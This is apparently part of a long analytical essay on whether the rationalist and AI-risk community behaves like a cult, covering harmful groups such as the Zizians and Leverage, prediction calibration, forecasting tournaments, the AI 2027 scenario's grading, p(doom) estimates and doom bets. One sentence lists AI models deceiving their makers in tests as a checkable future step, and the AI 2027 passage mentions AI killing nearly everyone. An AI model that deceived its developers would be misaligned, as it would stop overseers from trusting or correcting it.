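Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview, and the courts have yet to establish who did what. The strongest evidence that belief played a role is the case of Maximilian Snyder, whom police arrested over the landlord's killing. Before that, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody was in a position to deprive him of sleep or isolate him from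 his friends.

Several interviewees said the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult. Brennan reads the essays as an implicit promise that anyone who learns to think better can solve all their problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. The promise is false, and it appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work, or transgender and cut off from their families. Some wanted an authority who would perfect their minds and give them a part in saving the world.

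Brennan does not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting to be that authority. Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation, so he has apparently followed much of his own advice to leaders. But that advice protects a group only if the group's leader follows it, and other people can use Yudkowsky's promises without his help.

Taylor, whom Brennan also interviewed, pointed to the community's distrust of conventional thinking. Rationalists who decide that society is badly wrong may try to work everything out for themselves, and some aren't able to. Others look for someone wiser to follow. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. Brennan adds that rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and act on them even when this means breaking the rules. Brennan defends both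 habits, which helped rationalists see the danger of COVID-19 early. But a person who lives by an unusual theory depends heavily on it being right, and someone who took the theory from others may not be able to judge whether it is.

People who believe that AI may soon kill everyone, but who lack the skills to help prevent it, attach themselves to any project that looks useful, and the unlucky ones end up in a harmful group. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought that a sense of cosmic importance makes small things seem big and big things seem small, until a gunfight with the police seems no more remarkable than an argument about the dishes.

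The belief does not always have this effect. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House. He told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, and he did both. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan thinks his housemates made the difference by turning his idealism into skills.

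Isolation made the groups' problems worse. When a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. Many researchers at Leverage got their work, housing, food, therapy, friends and lovers through the organisation. Its teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams could not check the others. The wider community added to the isolation by making Leverage's members justify themselves at parties, so the members started going to fewer parties.

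Yudkowsky's advice covers only part of this. He had warned against groups that threaten dissenters or deprive people of sleep, but he wrote mostly about admiration for an idea, not about employers who are also their employees' landlords and therapists. Leverage's experience even casts doubt on his advice to be slow to expel people. It disliked firing anyone and moved misfits from team to team, so people stayed who were hurting others or being hurt by its methods.

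Brennan therefore advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the movement, and choose activities with an external measure of success. Members should stay friends with anyone in a troubled group without making them defend it, and be honest with newcomers about their chances of a job in AI safety. Brennan also tells readers to distrust long, abstract arguments, especially ones that conclude that hurting people is fine or that one thing matters more than everything else. Brennan doesn't mention that many versions of the argument for AI catastrophe fit the second description, and that a reader who follows this rule should therefore believe them somewhat less.

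### A race to prove devotion

Oliver Habryka (2023), in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, gives beliefs a smaller part. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted to explain not only Leverage and the Zizians but also FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by effective altruists, which collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Habryka thinks that the main cause is the ordinary wish to fit in, and that about 90% of people would adopt extreme beliefs or commit violence under the right social pressure. The pressure builds up in stages:

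1. A fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible.
2. Members win respect by showing that they live up to it.
3. Insecure members, or members competing for something scarce, make larger sacrifices and profess more extreme beliefs.
4. People who don't want to keep up leave. This raises the standard for those who remain, and the race goes on.

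Habryka argues that most people never go through this because groups that drive their members to extremes tend to destroy themselves, while moderate religions last for centuries. Rationalist groups are too new for this selection to have removed the dangerous ones. Their standards are also riskier than most, because people who compete to change the world can end up committing fraud, whereas monks who compete in devotion may end up meditating all day. Intelligence offers limited protection, because members follow what they think everyone else believes the standard is, which can be much stupider than what any of them privately believes.

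Habryka thought this explanation was at most 50% likely to be right. He found it more plausible because Yudkowsky had described something similar before the community had produced any such groups. That is a fair reason to doubt that the explanation is just hindsight, but Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling relied on the flying-saucer study, which has since been discredited.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a simpler theory, that effective altruism and rationalism are not cults, because nobody controls them and members can leave, but contain enough of the ingredients that someone can easily make one. If a small company or group house combines these ingredients with an unethical or unwell leader, members who object risk losing their income or their home. Habryka replied that lists of cult traits explain little, since academia also has rituals and jargon. The commenter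 answered that the bad cases seemed to cluster among rationalists in the Bay Area, where the ingredients are most concentrated, and not in places like a Belgian university's meetup. Habryka disputed the pattern, saying that FTX mattered at least ten times as much to him as all the other cases and had little to do with either rationalists or the Bay Area.

### Getting out of bed after the Singularity

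Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, describes how a person can be unsettled without any group pressure. Over twelve years she had talked to a few hundred people who were coming to take the Singularity seriously, and she thought this change often unsettled them more than losing a childhood religion.

A believer may think that getting up in the morning is worthwhile, and that caring about friends is fine, because God says so. Both are still true for an atheist, but a new atheist may need time to work out why. Salamon saw the same confusion in people who had just accepted that AI might end or transform everything. One wondered whether buying hot cocoa was now indefensible. Another went to the beach because it was on a to-do list, and could no longer enjoy it. Some asked whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high, and some concluded that they should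 let a random person at MIRI direct their careers.

Salamon thought CFAR had added to the problem. As a mathematics tutor, she had noticed that she was unconsciously training her students to act as if they understood her, which hid from her how little they were learning. She called this "reality-masking" and suspected that CFAR had done a fair amount of it. People arrive at a workshop with habits that protect them from nonsense. They say "I don't know" when they lack good evidence, recoil from ideas that seem distasteful, pursue several goals at once and do things because it's their job. These habits also get in the way of thinking about AI risk, so a teacher who wants to help with that may weaken them, leaving the student less protected against the next strange idea, which may be false.

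Alexander called this same protection a social safety valve, and Salamon's concern about it is more damaging to the movement than the stories about demons. She reports that a fair number of people went into AI alignment after CFAR workshops and partly credited the workshops. If the workshops made people more willing to accept strange claims in general, they would have produced such recruits whether or not AI was dangerous. The number of clever people who are worried would then be weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than it seems.

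Her own evidence is clearly biased, because people who accepted the idea calmly had less reason to seek out a long conversation with her. She thought that researchers do better work when they can picture the danger vividly, so she didn't want them to distance themselves from it. CFAR had helped some people feel safe enough to try picturing it, although at least one later told her that this had been a mistake.

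### Where the three explanations disagree

Brennan, Habryka and Salamon all think that isolation or deference makes matters worse, but their accounts lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who is most at risk | What should make a group worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan: groups turn inward and act on untested beliefs | People with few outside ties who live by a grand theory | Long sessions analysing members | Practical work that can visibly fail |
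| Habryka: members compete to prove devotion | The most insecure | Steep differences in status, and frequent departures | Belonging to several groups, less secrecy, surveys of what members really think |
| Salamon: a huge new belief unsettles ordinary judgement | Newcomers to AI risk, even on their own | Teaching that weakens common-sense defences | Talking to people who have been through it |

FTX is hard to square with Brennan's account, because it had customers, prices and accounts, and few organisations get more frequent feedback on whether they are succeeding. Practical work may stop people from believing in demons without stopping them from stealing. Habryka's account fits FTX better if the company kept purging people who weren't committed enough, but that was only his best guess about what happened there.

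Habryka's explanation, that people go to extremes to fit in with a group, doesn't easily account for Snyder, who mostly read a blog and had no group to impress, unless he was trying to earn a place in one. Leverage fits the explanation only in part, because it had plenty of ambition and insecurity but was reluctant to get rid of anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Habryka's essay objected that people who join a movement for companionship or personal advantage seem much saner than its devoted enthusiasts. If the commenter is right, wanting to fit in may protect more people than it harms.

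A commenter in the same discussion raised a good objection to Brennan, arguing that Charles Manson's followers were crazy because their murders made little sense even if a race war was coming, not because they believed one was. Likewise, caring about what AI might do to animals gives no one a sensible reason to kill a landlord. A belief can help to explain violence, but most people who hold it will do nothing violent, so something else has to explain why a few do.

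Salamon's account explains guilt about cocoa better than it explains murder, and Blume's experience shows that believing the stakes are cosmic can motivate a person as well as incapacitate him. But Salamon's account makes the clearest prediction about the present. Far more people take AI catastrophe seriously now than in 2020, so if the account is right, trouble with work, friendships and honesty should be much more common, mostly among people outside any group that a journalist would call a cult. Researchers could test this by surveying newcomers before and after they become convinced.

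### How unusual is this?

Brennan's title implies that there are many rationalist cults, but nobody has counted the groups or their members. In the 2021 discussion of Leverage, one commenter guessed that there were about 50 small rationalist and effective-altruist groups. Brennan names three harmful ones, Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians, which would be an alarming 6% of 50. If a proper count found 500 shared houses, start-ups and research teams, and no more harmful ones, the figure would be 0.6%. To judge either figure, readers would also need the rate among start-ups, churches or other Californian group houses. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". All six deaths are linked to a single group, so they are very little evidence of the risk in the others.

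Insiders have also done most of the investigating. They knew whom to ask and got franker answers than a stranger would, but they were sometimes writing about friends and former employers, and outsiders cannot easily check what they wrote. Habryka, who once worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that it had caused "enormous harm" in its early days. When readers asked how, he said he would look for his old comments, and later reported that he had searched for five or ten minutes without finding them.

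Even a reliable rate of misconduct would be almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but it would bear on how far to trust the judgement of people who belonged to such groups. On that question, Brennan argues in the rationalists' favour that their clearest successes have concerned events in the world, such as the pandemic, while the harmful groups went wrong mainly about human nature. AI catastrophe would also be an event in the world, but people soon learned who had been right about the pandemic, whereas they can hold a belief about extinction for decades without that kind of correction.

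### What the organisations changed

Leverage changed the most. On the LessWrong reference page, the part that kept the name after the break-up says it narrowed its focus, separated work from personal life and explained itself more to the public. Outsiders can check whether it publishes more, but not whether it keeps work and personal life separate. A commenter noticed that it had also switched to entirely different research, and took this as a tacit admission about the old methods.

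CFAR published an account of its failings over Dill. When serious allegations arose about someone else, it consulted Julia Wise, an effective altruist whom its staff trusted to recognise such problems. Salamon's 2020 essay also mentions a class that "used to" teach people not to do things just because they were part of their job, and a new curriculum CFAR was trying out that was meant to do less damage to ordinary habits.

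Commenters on Curzi's account also proposed that organisations face independent investigation, that somebody publish who had worked where and when, and that organisers read out warnings at events for newcomers. In the thread, a former CFAR employee posted a list of its staff from 2015 to 2018, but nobody took on the larger jobs. Salamon wrote that neither she nor anyone she knew of was putting in the effort needed to safeguard a community of many hundreds. Four years later, Brennan still thought it necessary to tell rationalists not to get their job, their home and their therapy from the same people.

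## Calibration: keeping score of predictions

Scored predictions give outsiders something to count, which most of the community's advice against cult dynamics does not, and defenders of the movement have used them to answer the religion charge directly. After the economist Tyler Cowen called the movement "just another kind of religion", the economist Bryan Caplan replied in a post for Econlib (2017) with a graph of how often Scott Alexander's predictions for 2016 had come true at each level of confidence. Caplan joked that such "scrupulous rationality" came close to the divine, but he denied that it was religion.

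A prophet seldom says how sure he is and doesn't publish an error rate, and his followers can remember the prophecy that came true and forget the rest. Someone who puts a probability, such as 70%, on each of a hundred dated claims and scores them all a year later gives critics a way to show if he is overconfident, though they may still be unable to show that he is wrong about AI.

### How the scoring works

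People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Most people are not well calibrated. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, statements that untrained people make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. People can practise calibration on hundreds of factual questions in a few hours.

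The Brier score turns a set of forecasts into one number. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average of these squares is the score, and lower is better. Suppose a woman gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven costs her (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the other three costs her 0.9², or 0.81. Her score is

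(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25

A forecaster can be right seven times out of ten and still score 0.25, the same as someone who claims to know nothing and says 50% every time.

| What the forecaster said about the same ten events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven that happened, 10% for the three that didn't | 0.01 |

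A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated if seven of them happen, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which seven. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Scott Alexander's forecasts every year, wrote in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* that calibration is important but "a small part of making good predictions".

The Brier score is also lenient towards people who wrongly dismiss a disaster. If one person gives a disaster a one-in-a-million chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, their Brier penalties are 1.00 and 0.81. Their logarithmic penalties are 19.9 and 3.3, which better reflects how badly the first person misled anyone who listened.

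### Alexander's yearly lists

From 2014 Alexander made a list of predictions each year and scored it afterwards. He included elections, share prices and the pandemic, as well as his weight and whether his friends would stay together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021) he explained that he wanted to learn how well he could tell what he knew, not to look like an expert on these subjects.

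A reader copied the 2016 results under Caplan's post. Alexander published the others on Astral Codex Ten, in *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*. He treats a 10% forecast as a 90% forecast of the opposite, so the scale starts at 50%.

| Alexander's confidence | Right in 2016 | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 49% |
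| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 53% |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 76% |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 77% |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 89% |

This is a good record, though it is weaker in the middle. The things he called 80% likely happened hardly more often than those he called 70% likely, but with about sixty forecasts at each level that could be bad luck. The 50% row means little, because he could have worded any of those claims the other way round. He is well calibrated, but the forecasts in the table are only modestly more accurate than always saying 50%, with a combined Brier score of about 0.19 compared with 0.25.

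Not everyone who tries this does as well. In Slow Boring's *Predictions are hard*, the political commentator Matthew Yglesias reported that only 50% of the forecasts he made with 90% confidence had come true, and 29% of those he made with 70% confidence. He wrote that the record made him want to curl up in a ball, but also that keeping score had made him a little slower to make overconfident predictions. The practice can therefore produce embarrassing results and change someone's behavior, as a real safeguard should be able to do.

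Alexander's own bad year was 2020, when he was about 10% overconfident. He traced most of his mistakes to two errors: expecting lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and failing to foresee a dispute with the *New York Times*. One wrong belief about the pandemic had ruined many predictions, so a hundred predictions may test far fewer than a hundred beliefs. He also wondered whether the strangeness of the year partly excused him. If strange years come occasionally and without warning, a well-calibrated person should look slightly underconfident in normal years, as he had in 2019 (by 4%), and very overconfident in strange ones. The argument is sound, but it implies that a forecaster's record in normal years reveals little about how they will do in a strange one, including a year with an AI catastrophe.

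In 2021 he was slightly underconfident. Mowshowitz, who had seen his numbers first, got a better score, and prediction markets beat them both.

The lists have other limits as answers to the religion charge. Alexander redacted about a quarter of the 2020 predictions to protect people's privacy, so readers have to trust his scoring of those. None of the predictions he published for 2020 or 2021 was about what AI would be able to do. One commenter on Caplan's post suspected that a person could fill such a list with things he was sure of without noticing. Another asked for a controlled study of more than one person.

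### What LessWrong's surveys found

LessWrong's surveys cover many people, though they are not controlled studies. In 2012 over a thousand respondents guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born (1701) and gave the chance that they were within twenty years of it. Those who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time, and those who were about 80% sure were right 36% of the time. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) called this "atrocious". Its author hoped that casual readers were to blame, but the results were just as bad among the roughly 210 people who had been members for at least two years and had earned at least 100 points from other readers' votes.

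Asking a thousand people one question is closer to a sample of one than a sample of a thousand, because a single misleading clue could have fooled nearly everyone in the same direction. The median guess for Bayes's birth year was 1780, and the recent popularity of Bayesian statistics makes a later year seem natural. The philosophy paper *Being Rational and Being Wrong* questions the common inference from such quiz results that people are more confident than their evidence warrants.

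A later survey used ten questions. The 1,141 people who answered properly expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points. The gap was about 1.5 percentage points among people who had at least 1,000 points from readers' votes or had attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality. But the gap was equally small among people with high scores on intelligence and college-entrance tests. The community may therefore attract well-calibrated people without making anyone better calibrated.

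More recent figures give even less support to the idea that membership helps. The 80 people who answered all the scorable questions in the 2023 survey had an average Brier score of 0.213. Those who had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences averaged 0.212. People who had been members for more than five years averaged 0.202, but the organiser thought the difference was too small to trust. The person with the worst score had read nearly all of the Sequences, and the person with the best had read less than a quarter. In 2024 respondents guessed the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo, which is 882. None of them came within 10% of the answer, though on average they had given themselves a 20% chance of doing so.

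Alexander also used the surveys to test whether membership makes people credulous. Critics often cite cryonics as something only a gullible group would pay for. He compared 93 newcomers, who had been reading for under six months and had no points, with 134 people who had been members for over two years and had more than 1,000 points.

| | Newcomers | Long-standing members |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that cryonics will work for a typical patient | 21% | 15% |
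| Same question a year earlier | 15% | 12% |
| Signed up for cryonics | 0% | 13% |

Belief appears to have fallen slightly with time spent in LessWrong, although the difference was only marginally significant. If LessWrong worked as a sect does, belief should have risen. Willingness to act did rise, and Alexander concluded that long-standing members had learned to take ideas seriously, like someone who buys a lottery ticket after working out that this particular lottery pays more than it costs.

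Commenters objected that long-standing members were probably older and richer, and had friends who had signed up. They added that people who thought cryonics silly could have left, or that the sceptics and the customers could be different people. One commenter found that, among long-standing members, those who had signed up gave cryonics an average chance of 26%, while those who hadn't gave it 12%. So there may be no group of members who doubt cryonics but pay for it anyway. Alexander reportedly no longer stands by the essay. The data are still mild evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that the longer people stay, the more they believe. They don't measure belief in AI catastrophe, on which members were divided at the time. When the 2012 survey asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, 13.5% chose unfriendly AI and 23% chose an engineered pandemic.

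### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts about AI are more relevant here than forecasts about Alexander's weight or Tokyo's railways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

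By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to the AI progress that then occurred:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
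| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent. The true figure is much lower, because language models that improve faster than expected will tend to beat expectations on all four.

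The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on some questions. They expected companies to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They were less accurate on the price of green hydrogen too. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy on the first and hurt it on the second. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule predicting no change.

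The organisers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but they found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks. A sceptic can therefore no longer settle the matter by citing the best forecasters' estimate of only 0.38% for AI extinction, especially as those forecasters gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to the AI progress that arrived within three years. The results don't support believers either, because the more accurate participants were not more worried. The test is rough, as it used only 38 questions on several subjects, and few were about AI.

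More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked 22 people who disagree about AI to look together for events by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This exercise is one of the best safeguards anyone in the dispute has tried, because each side has to say in advance what would count against its view.

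### Two stories with dates in them

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI development. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader in 2025 could have taken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute.

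Kokotajlo deserves credit for the post, since few people in 2021 tried anything so specific. But the verdict comes from Alexander, his co-author on the sequel, and the post can't be given a Brier score because it is a story without probabilities. If many people had written such stories, the best of them would look impressive even if they had all been guessing. To find out how unusual Kokotajlo's was, somebody would have to collect other scenarios from 2021 and grade them blind.

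In the sequel, "AI 2027", AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Readers have disagreed about whether this was a forecast or a warning. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, but they knew any particular detail might be unlikely.

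Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that, on the things it could measure, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
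| When that company's value reached $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Averaging the fifteen individual predictions would have given the writers a better result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, so the writers averaged by category instead. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete was on schedule according to the corrected curve, but at only 66% of the pace in the published one.

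The writers graded descriptive predictions more generously. They judged most of these to be on track, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in theory but bungle tasks in practice, though they admitted that at least one had been easy. A reader asked how they could grade a prediction about the leading company's lead without saying which company was leading. Another prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently", which could mean every day or every few months. Outsiders can at least check the numbers, which are in a public spreadsheet.

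Other forecasters also erred in both directions that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of people's predictions for the year. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by December, but the best was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

The writers moved their dates later over 2025, and by the end of that year Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the writers' timelines slightly further.

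Kokotajlo changed his date before it arrived, moved it both later and earlier, and published his reasons. Critics may see this as what sects do when the world fails to end, but a sect usually changes the date after the day has passed and moves it later. At the end of 2025 he put the milestone nearly four years away, and the following spring he put it little more than two years away, which made his forecast easier to prove wrong. But that forecast is only about when AI will write software. Everything in the scenario could happen on time up to the end of 2027 without testing the ending that Pinker mocked, in which AI kills nearly everyone.

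### A forecast nobody can mark

People in the AI safety community often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. The answers vary widely. In February 2026, 59 people who work on such risks gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, about 65 times the superforecasters' median for extinction. Small changes in the question also affect the answers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, over half the AI researchers gave at least 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, but *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* cites a median of about 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

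Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that without numbers, people find it much harder to discuss where they disagree. That is a good reason to state a p(doom), but it doesn't show that the figure is accurate, and the usual way of checking doesn't work.

Suppose Hubinger is right to give extinction a 10% chance within ten years. If it happens, his Brier score is 0.81 and a person who said 0% scores 1, but nobody survives to calculate the scores. If it doesn't happen, Hubinger scores 0.01 and the other person scores a perfect 0. As with taw's class of failed prophecies, people can only keep a record if they survive, and in that record the person who saw no danger scores better.

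Survival also does little to show which of two moderate estimates is more accurate. The superforecasters' median estimate implies a 99.6% chance that people will still be here in 2100, and the experts' implies a 97% chance. If people are still here then, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1, after a wait of 78 years.

Good calibration on ordinary questions should give us some reason to trust a person's estimate of extinction risk. Someone who has learned that half of their 90% predictions are wrong will probably be more careful with every number they give. But they learned this by seeing how their predictions turned out, which they won't be able to do for extinction. The probabilities are also too small to practise on. Among a hundred events, a true rate of 1% produces one occurrence on average and a rate of 3% produces three, a difference that luck could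 easily create or hide. Long-range practice is rare even among organisations that keep score. When Open Philanthropy reviewed its staff's 2,850 forecasts, 743 had come due, with a Brier score of 0.217, and only 13% of all the forecasts looked four or more years ahead.

Scorekeepers can only check predictions about the steps on the way, such as whether AI models become capable as fast as people expected, whether the models deceive their makers in tests, and whether companies respond. People who keep getting these wrong have less claim to be heard about the last step, though even someone with a good record could be wrong about it.

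### Yudkowsky's near-certainty

Yudkowsky taught the community to hold beliefs by degrees, but the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its prediction without qualification. Some of the strongest criticism of his certainty comes from people close to the movement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate philosopher accused Yudkowsky of being frequently and confidently wrong, citing his views on consciousness, decision theory and the minds of animals. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought parts of the attack were unfair, but agreed that Yudkowsky was far too sure of himself on all three subjects. The commenter also called his and Soares's confidence about AI doom "genuinely crazy".

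Yudkowsky responded at length to the first philosophical point, which was about whether a being physically identical to a person could lack consciousness. He declined to answer most of the rest because the post had made personal attacks before giving any evidence for them. He added that he had shown the author to be wrong on the points he took first, so readers should expect the others to be no better. That is a lot to conclude from so few points, and the author didn't accept that he was wrong about the first.

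Another reader gave a better defence, arguing that anyone who writes about many subjects for decades will make mistakes, so three examples chosen by a critic can't show that Yudkowsky is often wrong. The philosopher also pointed out that Soares had co-written a defence of the pair's decision theory for a leading journal, which is hard to reconcile with calling it crankery. Neither side could produce an error rate, because philosophical disputes aren't settled by a set date and Yudkowsky has no yearly scorecard like Alexander's.

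A well-calibrated forecaster can say 99% as long as such claims turn out wrong only about once in a hundred times, and all three of Alexander's 99% predictions for 2016 came true. The book's title is also conditional. Someone could accept it and still think that humanity will probably survive because governments will stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. The complaint has to be that Yudkowsky lacks the evidence for so extreme a number. He needs a lot of evidence, since going from 90% to 99% takes as much as going from 1% to 10%. Both multiply the odds by eleven.

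A defender can reply by applying Pinker's complaint about long chains of reasoning to survival instead of doom. If survival requires five steps to go right, each with an even chance, then doom is 97% likely, so a reasonable person could reach a very high number. But if each step has an 80% chance, survival is 33% likely, and it may well be more likely than that, since a government competent enough to pass the first step is more likely to pass the second. Near-certainty of doom requires low odds of success at almost every step, and people who study the problem full-time disagree about those odds.

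Yudkowsky's claim is easier to test than Hubinger's in one respect. If a company builds a superhuman AI with something like present methods, and everyone is alive and well twenty years later, Yudkowsky was badly wrong, but the same outcome would be little evidence against someone who said 10%. Until a company builds one, the two may expect much the same news every year, in which case scoring their predictions can't distinguish between them.

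## Betting: putting money on beliefs

Nobody has to keep a scorecard, and someone who does badly on one loses only some pride. Many rationalists, and several economists they admire, therefore hold that people who state a belief confidently should be ready to bet on it. Their slogan is the title of the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), in which he argued that the election forecaster Nate Silver should bet publicly on that year's presidential election. People who only talk can exaggerate without losing anything, but a person who bets on an exaggeration will lose money on average.

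The odds people accept also suggest what they believe. A woman who risks $30 to win $10 will lose money in the long run unless she wins at least 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%, of such bets. If she calls something certain but refuses those terms, either she is less sure than she says or she dislikes gambling.

Tabarrok also wanted to keep Silver from slanting a forecast to suit his own bet. He proposed that a blind trust bet part of Silver's salary, choose the side at random and tell him which side only after the election. If the trust bets at the odds in Silver's forecast, his average gain is zero whatever he forecasts. But for a bet that pays $1, the square of his gain or loss equals his Brier penalty, so someone who dislikes large swings in income would want to forecast accurately.

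Other economists doubted that bets reveal so much. Noah Smith had placed a set of bets that he couldn't lose overall, so they revealed nothing about his opinions. Tabarrok answered in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that most bets are hard to cancel out, and that people think more carefully before they speak if they may have to bet. Tyler Cowen feared that the custom would "become a tax upon ideas", and said that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that investments cover only a narrow range of questions. He thought the tax fell on people who think out loud and then won't back down when listeners offer good criticism.

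### How to bet on the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. Yudkowsky tried to solve this in a 2007 post, "The Apocalypse Bet". Suppose you expect the apocalypse in 2020 and I expect it in 2030. I pay you a fixed sum every year until 2020, and if the world is still here, you then pay me twice as much every year until 2030. According to John_Maxwell in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, Yudkowsky later realised that this wouldn't work. One difficulty is that the payments amount to a loan, and people have many reasons to want a loan besides expecting the apocalypse.

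The same difficulty affects the bet that Yudkowsky made ten years later with Bryan Caplan. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

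It is tempting to read $100 against $200 as even odds, and to conclude that Yudkowsky gave doom by 2030 at least a 50% chance. But most people would rather have money now than in thirteen years. Suppose that, leaving doom aside, Yudkowsky valued $100 in 2017 as much as that sum with yearly interest at a rate r in 2030. If p is the chance that he never has to repay, the bet is worth taking when

(1 − p) × 200 ≤ 100 × (1 + r)¹³

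so p must be at least 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

| Yearly rate at which he would trade later money for money now | What $100 in 2017 is worth to him in 2030 | Smallest chance of doom that justifies the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $201 | none |

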